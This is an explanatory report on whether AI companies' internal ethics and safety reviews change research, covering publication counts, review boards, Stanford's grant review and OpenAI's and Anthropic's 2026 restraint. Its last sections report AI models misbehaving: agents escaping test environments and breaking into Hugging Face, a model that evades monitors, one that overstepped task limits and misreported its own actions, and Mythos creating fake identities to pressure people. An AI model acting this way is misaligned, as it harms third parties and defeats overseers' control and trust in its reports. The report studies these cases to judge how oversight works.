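Job losses are also hard to trace to any one developer, so OpenAI's decision to hire economists is slight evidence of a wider concern, unless it mainly wanted them to make its case to governments. Fortune (2024) reported that the team belonged to a group called AGI Readiness until October 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the group and moved its staff to other teams.

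### Disputes over what researchers may disclose

Reuters, the *Financial Times* and *WIRED* all depended on researchers willing to talk. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that some Google DeepMind employees in Britain had contracts forbidding them from ever criticising the company publicly, even after they left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military work. She ignored the restriction and spoke to the BBC. Other employees then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion.

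A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. Google has also removed the lasting ban from new contracts and pointed to internal channels for reporting safety concerns. The employees wanted it to change the old contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, calls the arrangement a censorship regime, though a clause that Google says it doesn't enforce may come as much from old legal boilerplate as from any plan. Researchers who aren't sure that Google won't enforce it may keep quiet anyway, so a lack of leaks is poor evidence that a company hasn't suppressed anything.

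A month earlier, OpenAI had parted with three researchers who, it told CBS News, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) adds that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The decision was not about a paper, but if the material was evidence of a danger, the dismissals could discourage others from raising one. If it was trade secrets or details of OpenAI's security, any company might dismiss staff for sharing it.

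### Counting what companies publish

A few cases cannot show how companies usually behave, so Strauss and colleagues counted papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a public research database and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", which cut the collection roughly in half, and used an OpenAI model to identify which of the remaining papers were about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 383 of which had a company author.

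Each paper was divided among its authors' institutions so that no single company got all the credit for a large joint project. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so companies didn't avoid the subject as a whole.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for terms linked to high-risk uses and faults, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers mentioned any of these terms in the title or abstract, compared with 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI products in use, and that those best placed to study these risks have financial and reputational reasons to underplay them.

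The results are more complicated when the counts are considered separately. Each percentage below is a count divided by the total number of generative AI papers, which is 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, coding errors and factual errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
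| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their published research as universities did to hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. They should have published little on the subject if they were simply hiding their products' faults. One explanation is that companies gain from this research because they can sell a more accurate chatbot. The gap in medicine may also have an ordinary cause, since universities often have medical schools and AI companies do not.

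The numbers are small, and the method misses some relevant work. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper about bad advice to "patients" that used neither word. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which companies publish at a model's release to describe its tests, although these often report faults. Their second explanation for the pattern is that many people at these companies worry more about unlikely catastrophes than about everyday harms. They consider this a mistake, but researchers who make it may sincerely care about safety.

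In 2024, Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers from three companies, a figure now mainly of historical interest. They included only papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there, and they acknowledge that their search therefore missed relevant work by DeepMind on interacting AI systems.

Delaney and colleagues also expected reputational concerns to deter companies from building deliberately misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers don't want, to test whether safety methods work on them. Such research could alarm the public and make a company easier to sue. Only one of the 80 papers was of this kind. But Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach despite these incentives. In October 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it detects misalignment in its own frontier models, so by then it was willing to discuss the problem openly.

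Broader counts suggest that companies' share of AI research peaked some years ago. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14% in relative terms. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of experimental papers with a company author at five large AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The remaining company papers document their methods better. One possible reason is that companies now mostly publish research that no longer gives them an advantage or that helps their reputation.

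### Why published papers cannot show what a company suppressed

Readers can't tell from the number of unfavourable papers a company publishes whether its reviewers blocked others. Suppose one company's staff write 100 papers, 20 of them unfavourable to its products, and its reviewers block 10 of those 20. Another company's staff write 90 papers, 10 of them unfavourable, and its reviewers block none. Both companies publish 90 papers, 10 of them unfavourable.

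Changes to a paper are just as hard to see. In a count like the one by Strauss and colleagues, a softened paper would look the same as an untouched one. A researcher may also abandon a subject before writing anything, and Google's rule about consulting lawyers and public relations staff in advance could have encouraged this.

A company can also avoid collecting the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts allegations by four Meta employees who gave internal documents to the US Congress. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children from its research on virtual reality, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

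The same authors examine a paper in which Facebook employees reported that removing several hateful accounts had reduced hate speech. They know of no published study by Facebook of a measure that failed, and they suspect this was not the first measure it tried. The choice of statistical standard can matter too. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, which means roughly that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than one time in ten. Research on the 2020 election used a stricter standard. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015, but adjusting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, and the result no longer counted as significant. This adjustment is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but Meta had applied a looser standard to the favorable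 results on well-being.

The published record can favour a company even when everyone acts honestly. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that a company can support scientists whose topics and methods tend to produce results it likes. The record can also make companies look worse than they are. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that academics publish attacks on AI systems because new attacks are interesting, while companies may keep their defences private. A reader who finds no paper on a defence might conclude that the company has none, even if it has used one for years and kept it secret to avoid helping attackers.

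Internal records could settle many of these questions. The most useful would be lists of the papers staff submitted for review, both favourable and unfavourable to the firm, with the reviewers' comments and the versions before and after review.

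## Whether review boards change research projects

A board that reviews a project before or during the work can rule out a data source, ask for another experiment or stop the project. Proposals seldom leak, so most of the evidence on whether boards do these things comes from interviews with the people involved and from figures that companies choose to publish.

### Eight boards and how they judged themselves

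Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight were in industry and the rest in government, universities and non-profits. Eight of the 17 said their organisation had a committee that reviewed algorithms. These committees covered the development and use of algorithms generally, so their work only partly overlaps with the review of AI research.

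| Sector | What the board reviewed | Who decided | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | Board had no decision power | None specified |
| Technology | Documentation | Board had no decision power | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Number of approvals; issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
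| Health | Everything | Co-chairs | Number of registered tools and reviews; outcomes of reviews |
| Health | Work whose developers asked for review | Board had no decision power | None specified |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Number of overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Lack of public failures |

Three of the boards could not stop a project, including the only one at a technology company. The five that could were all in health and finance. Finance companies were already closely regulated and had to manage the risks of their models, so their boards may have this power more because of outside rules than by choice. One technology company is too few to draw conclusions about the rest of the industry.

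Most of the measures of success count activity, and a board can approve a hundred tools without improving any of them. The number of issues caught before deployment comes closest to measuring an effect, but it also rises when developers get careless, and the developers might have caught some of the issues themselves. No interviewee could give a threshold for success on any measure.

A board that judges its success by a lack of public failures is measuring the firm's reputation. If a bank's model wrongly refused loans to thousands of people and nobody outside the bank noticed, the board's record would stay perfect, but a harmless, embarrassing error that reached the newspapers would spoil it. Public failures are also rare, so a board that did nothing would look successful in most years. One interviewee suggested another possible measure, a strong brand and no lawsuits. None of this proves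 that the boards cared only about image, since they may have chosen this kind of measure because public failures are easier to count than harms that never happened.

When asked about their work, 16 of the 17 participants volunteered a reason why responsible AI mattered. Seven, including everyone in health care, said that it made products trustworthy, which is good for patients and for sales. Six valued it for starting conversations about the limits of AI, and three gave a moral reason, such as being able to sleep at night. Hadley and colleagues deliberately chose people who did the practical work over people in leadership or marketing, so the answers are weak evidence of why an organisation's leaders pay for a board.

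Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen interviewees described a tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Some expected review staff to be vulnerable in a downturn, and one said they were often among the first to lose their jobs because ordinary performance measures did not capture the problems they prevented. Two interviewees, from finance and health care, disagreed. They said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive. In the study's summary, they put the well-being of patients and customers first, "especially for maintaining an organization's reputation". Those two organisations seem to have had both ethical and commercial reasons to maintain governance.

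In interviews by Hadley and colleagues, practitioners preferred a review board to a written policy that nobody enforces or a single overworked officer with too narrow a view. The researchers conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but they did not examine any projects, so they could not check whether a board had made one safer.

### A review that controlled the money

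In its first year, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covered 41 proposals for AI research, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The institute that awarded the grants would not release the money until the applicants had completed the review. The review's organisers asked researchers about its effect on particular projects.

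Applicants wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their work posed to society and what they would do about them. In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and argue it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific design decisions. After the institute picked the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from a review panel read each one and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel included philosophers, sociologists and medical researchers as well as computer scientists. Applicants whose projects caused the most concern had to answer the panel's comments, sometimes more than once.

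The panel asked for answers from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. Although it eventually supported all 41 projects, it raised ethical issues that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects, and some applicants made definite commitments. When the panel asked whether schools would use one team's AI tutors to replace teachers, the team committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress at work and had promised to take privacy seriously without explaining how. It eventually promised to describe its privacy protections in every paper, which is a weaker commitment because an oppressive employer could ignore the papers.

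In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the seed projects, 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced their project's design. Among those who had been through further rounds with the panel, 67% felt this way. In interviews with 16 researchers, however, only four could name something specific they had changed. One of them was rethinking the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were too early in their projects to say how. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data that worried the panel. The 58% probably overstates the effect, because it's easier to feel influenced than to point to a change.

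Of the researchers surveyed, 73% also agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer recalled that their team did not want to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms", so they spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology. Fear of embarrassment led the team to look for dangers, as a sincere safety reviewer would have wanted.

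Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few people had applied for the grants because of the review, so the participants may have been unusually interested in ethics. They had also designed the process they were evaluating, although they brought in interviewers from outside it. Most importantly, they had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the team that rethought its work around privacy would have done so anyway after talking to colleagues.

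Even if the effect at Stanford was real, it might not carry over to a company. The institute had little to lose by making an applicant wait, while the applicant needed the money. In a company, the executives who would have to withhold the money usually want the product too, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Seed projects are also cheap to redesign because they have barely begun. Changing a model after months of training costs far more, and the team may already have promised it to customers.

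A company can press its researchers to complete a review in ways that a university cannot. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it could require a review before a team gets new staff or interns, and it could presumably do the same with computing time, which AI teams can hardly work without. Such a requirement would probably matter. All the Stanford respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for an answer said they would do so only if they had to. The study does not show whether executives would keep the requirement when it delayed something valuable.

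### What company ethics staff say gets in the way

Interviews with people who do ethics work at technology companies suggest that many lack anything like the Stanford panel's control over funding. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The staff often found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they lacked the authority to require a change before launch or the budget to pay for one, such as replacing a faulty data set.

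Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if doing so would get in the way of a product launch. Siva, a director at a large company who did not work on ethics, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

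The staff had no authority, so they relied on persuasion. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product." This approach can work well when the safer product is also the better one, but it helps much less when a team should drop the product. Several interviewees described a case in which the right solution was not to use AI at all.

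Timing mattered too. Staff had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still choosing an idea, because their suggestions could shape the project. But teams often came to them after training a model, when the launch date was already set. A review that late could leave the team rushing to fix problems, if it could fix them at all.

Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, so employees who delayed a launch for ethical reasons could damage their careers. James, an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that slowing its product down would lose less money than leaving it alone. He never saw strong enough evidence. The company kept the risky feature unless someone could show that it was bad for business, which reversed the burden of proof that a safety reviewer would want.

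Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. James had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. An ethics worker who spent a year winning a product manager's trust might have to start again with a new manager.

Ali and colleagues still found that some interventions succeeded. Whether a problem got attention depended heavily on who was on the product team and how well the ethics worker knew them. The researchers call this decoupling, meaning a gap between formal rules and daily practice. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The 80% includes auditors who had only one recommendation rejected, so it doesn't show what share of all recommendations organisations ignored.

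These interviews are good evidence of how a review can fail, but not of how often it does. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, or the agreements may have kept the worst stories out of the study. One of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave the team inside knowledge but also a possible conflict of interest. Their policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), proposes regulation to make executives take ethics seriously and to protect staff who raise problems. Such regulation would directly address the lack of authority, but it would also make review less voluntary.

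### What Microsoft and Google count

Large companies could answer part of the question from their own records. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. It also handled more than 450 "Sensitive Uses" cases, in which an AI system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. That is about a quarter of the more than 1,900 such cases it has processed since 2019.

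Microsoft's account of these reviews doesn't include how many led to a change or a refusal. That number would be most informative for systems Microsoft builds for particular customers, because refusing one could mean turning away a paying customer. These systems made up nearly 30% of the year's Sensitive Uses cases. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications. That is a stronger claim than a count of reviews, but without a total, nobody can tell whether refusals are routine or very rare.

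The 2026 report does describe individual cases. Copilot Health, a chatbot for medical questions, went through a Sensitive Uses review in which the product team and Microsoft's responsible AI office identified unreliable sources and missing information as the two main dangers. For example, a user with a sore calf might not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions and to favour credible medical sources. However, a team building a health product would have had good reason to do this without a review, and Microsoft doesn't say which ideas came from the reviewers.

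The company made a slightly larger sacrifice with MAI-Image-1, an image generator. Testers found that it might include children when the user had not explicitly asked for them, as in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter stricter, even though it would then block some harmless pictures. The sacrifice was still very small, and a company worried about scandal would make it too, since few things would embarrass it more than a harmful picture of a child.

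Google gave more information about outcomes with its early figures. In December 2018, six months after publishing its AI principles, the company said it had completed more than 100 reviews. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reports that some led Google to modify research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading by computer, and to hold back general-purpose facial recognition. According to 9to5Google, the company also paused a "small number" of other product uses. Some of the modifications were clearer statements of a project's benefits and limitations, which may have changed the description of the work more than the work itself. Holding back facial recognition was a larger step, though it is unclear from the announcement whether executives would have done so without a review.

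Later figures are harder to interpret. In 2022, Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* listed three possible results of a review (approval, approval with conditions, and refusal) but gave no totals for them. It reported that the number of reviews leading to a model card or data card, a document describing a model or data set, had risen by 68% in a year. It didn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 25 reviews to 42. These cards may help customers use a model safely, but writing one doesn't make the model itself safer.

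The same update mentioned "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) said that the year's reviews had more than doubled, to more than 500. If so, there were probably only a few hundred in 2022, and at that rate it would have taken most of a decade to reach even two thousand. Google may have included short consultations in one figure and only full reviews in the other. Either way, the two figures can't be compared directly.

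Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a forum approves the release of Google DeepMind's models and that other groups review applications. It counts more than 350 exercises in which a team tried to make Google's systems misbehave, but does not state how many launches the reviewers approved, changed or refused. Google's figures therefore provide less information about outcomes than they did in 2018.

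Comparing reviewed products with unreviewed ones is also difficult because some teams may be more likely to seek review. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Blake Lemoine, then at Google, said that teams that got complaints from customers when things went wrong, such as YouTube, sought out ethics reviews, but he considered them exceptions. If he was right, this selection effect would distort the comparison and could even make the reviewed products look worse, because they were riskier to begin with.

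Outsiders who lack company records sometimes study public statements instead. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that only 16 used the word "ethics" or a closely related word. The articles from 2024 alone used "safe" or "safety" 687 times. These counts are useful evidence of how OpenAI wants the public to think about its work, but they can't show whether review changed a project, because how often a company writes about ethics may not reflect whether it refuses dangerous projects.

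### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would need a comparison group, which a large company could create by introducing review gradually. Suppose a company with 40 research teams plans to require a new review before any project gets computing time. It could start with ten teams and add another ten every three months, choosing the order at random so that the most careful teams could not all volunteer to go first. The teams still waiting would show what happens without the new review.

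Every team, including those still waiting, would file a dated proposal at the start of each project. Outside researchers would later compare it with what the team did, looking for changes they had defined in advance, such as dropping a source of data, adding a safeguard, limiting access or cancelling the project. For the savings coach, they might record that the team planned to train the chatbot on old customer conversations and then did not. Without an early proposal, a cancelled project might leave no record.

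The researchers who code the projects should not know which ones went through review. Two of them should independently code some of the same projects, to check that they agree on what counts as a substantial change. Bernstein and colleagues did something similar when they classified the ethical issues in the Stanford proposals. Their two coders agreed closely, averaging 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

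The table gives invented results for the share of projects that made a substantial safety change.

| | Before the first teams start review | After they start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that start review | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Teams still waiting | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The reviewed teams improved by 20 points, but the waiting teams also improved by 5, perhaps because a scandal elsewhere had made everyone more careful. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of 15 points, rather than the 20 that a company would credit to the review if it looked only at the reviewed teams.

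The number of projects also matters. If each percentage in the table came from 100 projects, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. With 400 projects behind each percentage, the range would narrow to 8 to 22 points, though in practice it would be somewhat wider because projects from the same team tend to resemble one another. A small AI developer would struggle to find the 1,600 projects this would require, but Microsoft reviews more than that in a year.

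People might object to leaving dangerous projects unreviewed for the sake of an experiment. The company could keep its existing checks for the most dangerous work and introduce the new review gradually for everything else, but then the experiment wouldn't measure the new review's effect on the cases that matter most. Waiting teams might also hear what the reviewers were asking for and change their projects early, which would make the review look less effective than it was. Or they might rush risky projects through before their turn came, which would make it look more effective.

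A project team may later drop safeguards it agreed to, so the outside researchers should return after a year to check whether each one is still in use. They should also judge whether each safeguard reduced a real danger, because otherwise a board could score well by demanding hundreds of trivial changes.

A company unwilling to run an experiment could let researchers study the effects of its existing rules. Microsoft, for example, now asks employees a few factual questions about each generative AI project and automatically assigns requirements based on the answers. Researchers could compare projects that only just triggered the stricter requirements with similar ones that only just avoided them. This would be easier than a staged introduction, but the comparison would be unreliable if employees learned which answers led to less work.

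None of these designs would show why the company wanted the review. To test that, outside researchers could submit invented proposals without telling the reviewers, some embarrassing to the company but harmless and others dangerous but unlikely to attract attention, and see which ones the reviewers stopped. The researchers would need management's permission, and the companies most likely to give it are those that expect to do well.

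## When internal review stopped training or held back a model

Until a company allows an experiment of that kind, the best evidence that internal review can change a decision is a developer delaying or dropping work it wanted to finish. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training on its most capable models and later cancelled the release of one of them, and Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos. These were commercial frontier models, so holding them back risked money or a competitive lead, which was hardly true of withholding GPT-2.

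### How the Astra pause came about

In July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yang reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that researchers took about a week to notice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do. It had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the system. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all in tests for which the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards.

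| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, after the break-in | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work case by case |
| By about August 4 | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
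| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large frontier run it had held back |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Published Astra's system card |

OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause started. But it was over by August 18, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described it, so it must have begun by about August 4, before the company had its worrying results for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also presents the pause as a response to the break-in. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that it stopped much of OpenAI's model development, though OpenAI's own phrase, "certain frontier training", is narrower.

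The results for Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, triggered a separate rule. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that Astra might qualify. It acted on that possibility and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later.

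Under the new safeguards, OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Few of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had comparable authority to stop work.

### What the pause cost and what outsiders could check

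It isn't clear which body decided on the pause. In its posts, OpenAI says only that "we" slowed down. Under the framework, the company's leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Pachocki and Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the decision to journalists. But OpenAI's announcements don't mention a recommendation from the group, so the reviewers may have asked for the pause or the executives may have ordered it themselves.

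OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output. Monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing, since much of its work is not inference or is not monitored. Monitoring will continue to use this computing after the pause ends.

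The timing made any delay more expensive. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, when its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was over $11.5 billion. But OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout the pause. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later launches. OpenAI therefore gave up progress on future products more than current sales.

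Outsiders could verify very little of this. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In the same week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research". These statements confirm the plan, but nobody outside could see whether a training run had stopped. Outsiders would also be unable to tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly, and Liu reports that some commentators wondered whether laboratories might start citing safety to explain such runs.

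The OpenAI system card for Astra includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These evaluations could show how Astra behaved when it was released, but not how it would have behaved if OpenAI had kept to its original schedule.

### What became of the pause

On August 18 Mia Glaese, who was responsible for safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was still a long way from normal. The large run restarted ten days later. OpenAI said the run's new safety and security requirements were in place and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Astra came out less than four weeks after the August 7 announcement.

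OpenAI attached conditions to the release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, so that companies could use them for defence. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even when the task had nothing to do with security.

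Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, until then the most advanced model the company sold. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

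The pause probably explains only part of Astra's better behaviour. OpenAI describes the improvement as the culmination of several long-running projects, some of them concerned with the earliest stage of training, and most of that work must have come before August. The clearest results of the pause are stricter isolation of the research computers and wider monitoring. But OpenAI released Astra even though, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company acknowledged that the model could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions and had more control than earlier models over the written reasoning that monitors read.

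So the restraint changed the timing and terms of Astra's release, but Astra still came out. It may also have changed the company's routine. Li reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that Altman said in September that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before any reinforcement learning run it expected to raise capabilities substantially. Altman stressed that "pacing" meant going more slowly than the technology would allow, not stopping progress.

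### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On September 28, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

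Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The first tested whether it stayed within the limits of its task. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The second evaluation tested whether the model accurately reported what it had and had not done, which it sometimes failed to do.

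Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, so reviewers who considered only the product's appeal might have counted the change as an improvement.

This case is better evidence than the Astra pause that a safety test can overturn a commercial plan. OpenAI had scheduled the launch, but the model failed the tests and the launch did not happen. No publicly known accident involving the model forced the decision. Jain gave the reasons, but it isn't public whether her department could block the release by itself or had to persuade the leadership.

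The delay seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended launch date in October. GPT-6 Astra remained the flagship in the meantime. OpenAI also seems to have sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model in the same generation as the one held back, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares its prices with its successor's.

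According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra, and it scored higher on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI's managers knew in September that a better and cheaper model was weeks away, giving up GPT-6.1 Astra would have been much easier. They may not have known this, because training runs can produce worse models than expected and the next model might have failed the same tests.

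EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the replacement model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical dangers. The replacement was neither weaker nor obviously less dangerous, but OpenAI released it because it was satisfied with the safeguards. It had rejected the earlier model because of how it behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception, one of the faults that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI never released that model to the public, so customers and independent researchers can't test the two side by side.

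### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, but did not stop work on it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how both Anthropic and OpenAI had started releasing some models to selected partners first. There is a good safety argument for this. If a model can find security flaws, giving it first to people who repair software lets them fix some flaws before criminals can find them with a similar model.

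In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. More people therefore got access, but to a modified model. OpenAI later did much the same when it gave the public a version of Astra without its most advanced hacking abilities. Also in June, Anthropic published a warning about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development. It may have sincerely wanted a pause, but it did not wait for one before selling a version of Mythos.

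Penn's statement shows who explained the decision but not who made it. It is just as hard to establish how much the decision cost Anthropic. The company presumably lost sales to customers who wanted the full model, but according to Liu, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, so the restriction did not stop it from growing very fast. Limiting a model to selected partners can also give it prestige, which would offset some of the cost.

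Some independent evidence supports Anthropic's view that Mythos needed careful handling. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that the model had created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. This also shows a limit of restricted release, which controls who uses a model but doesn't by itself control what the model does for an approved user.

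### Rules, an accident or advertising

OpenAI's safety rules explain some of this restraint well. The company had defined the Critical threshold before any of its models came near it, and in August only OpenAI and perhaps a few outside experts knew that Astra might have reached it. A developer without such a rule could have used the same test scores as a selling point. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. The safety rules explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra even better.

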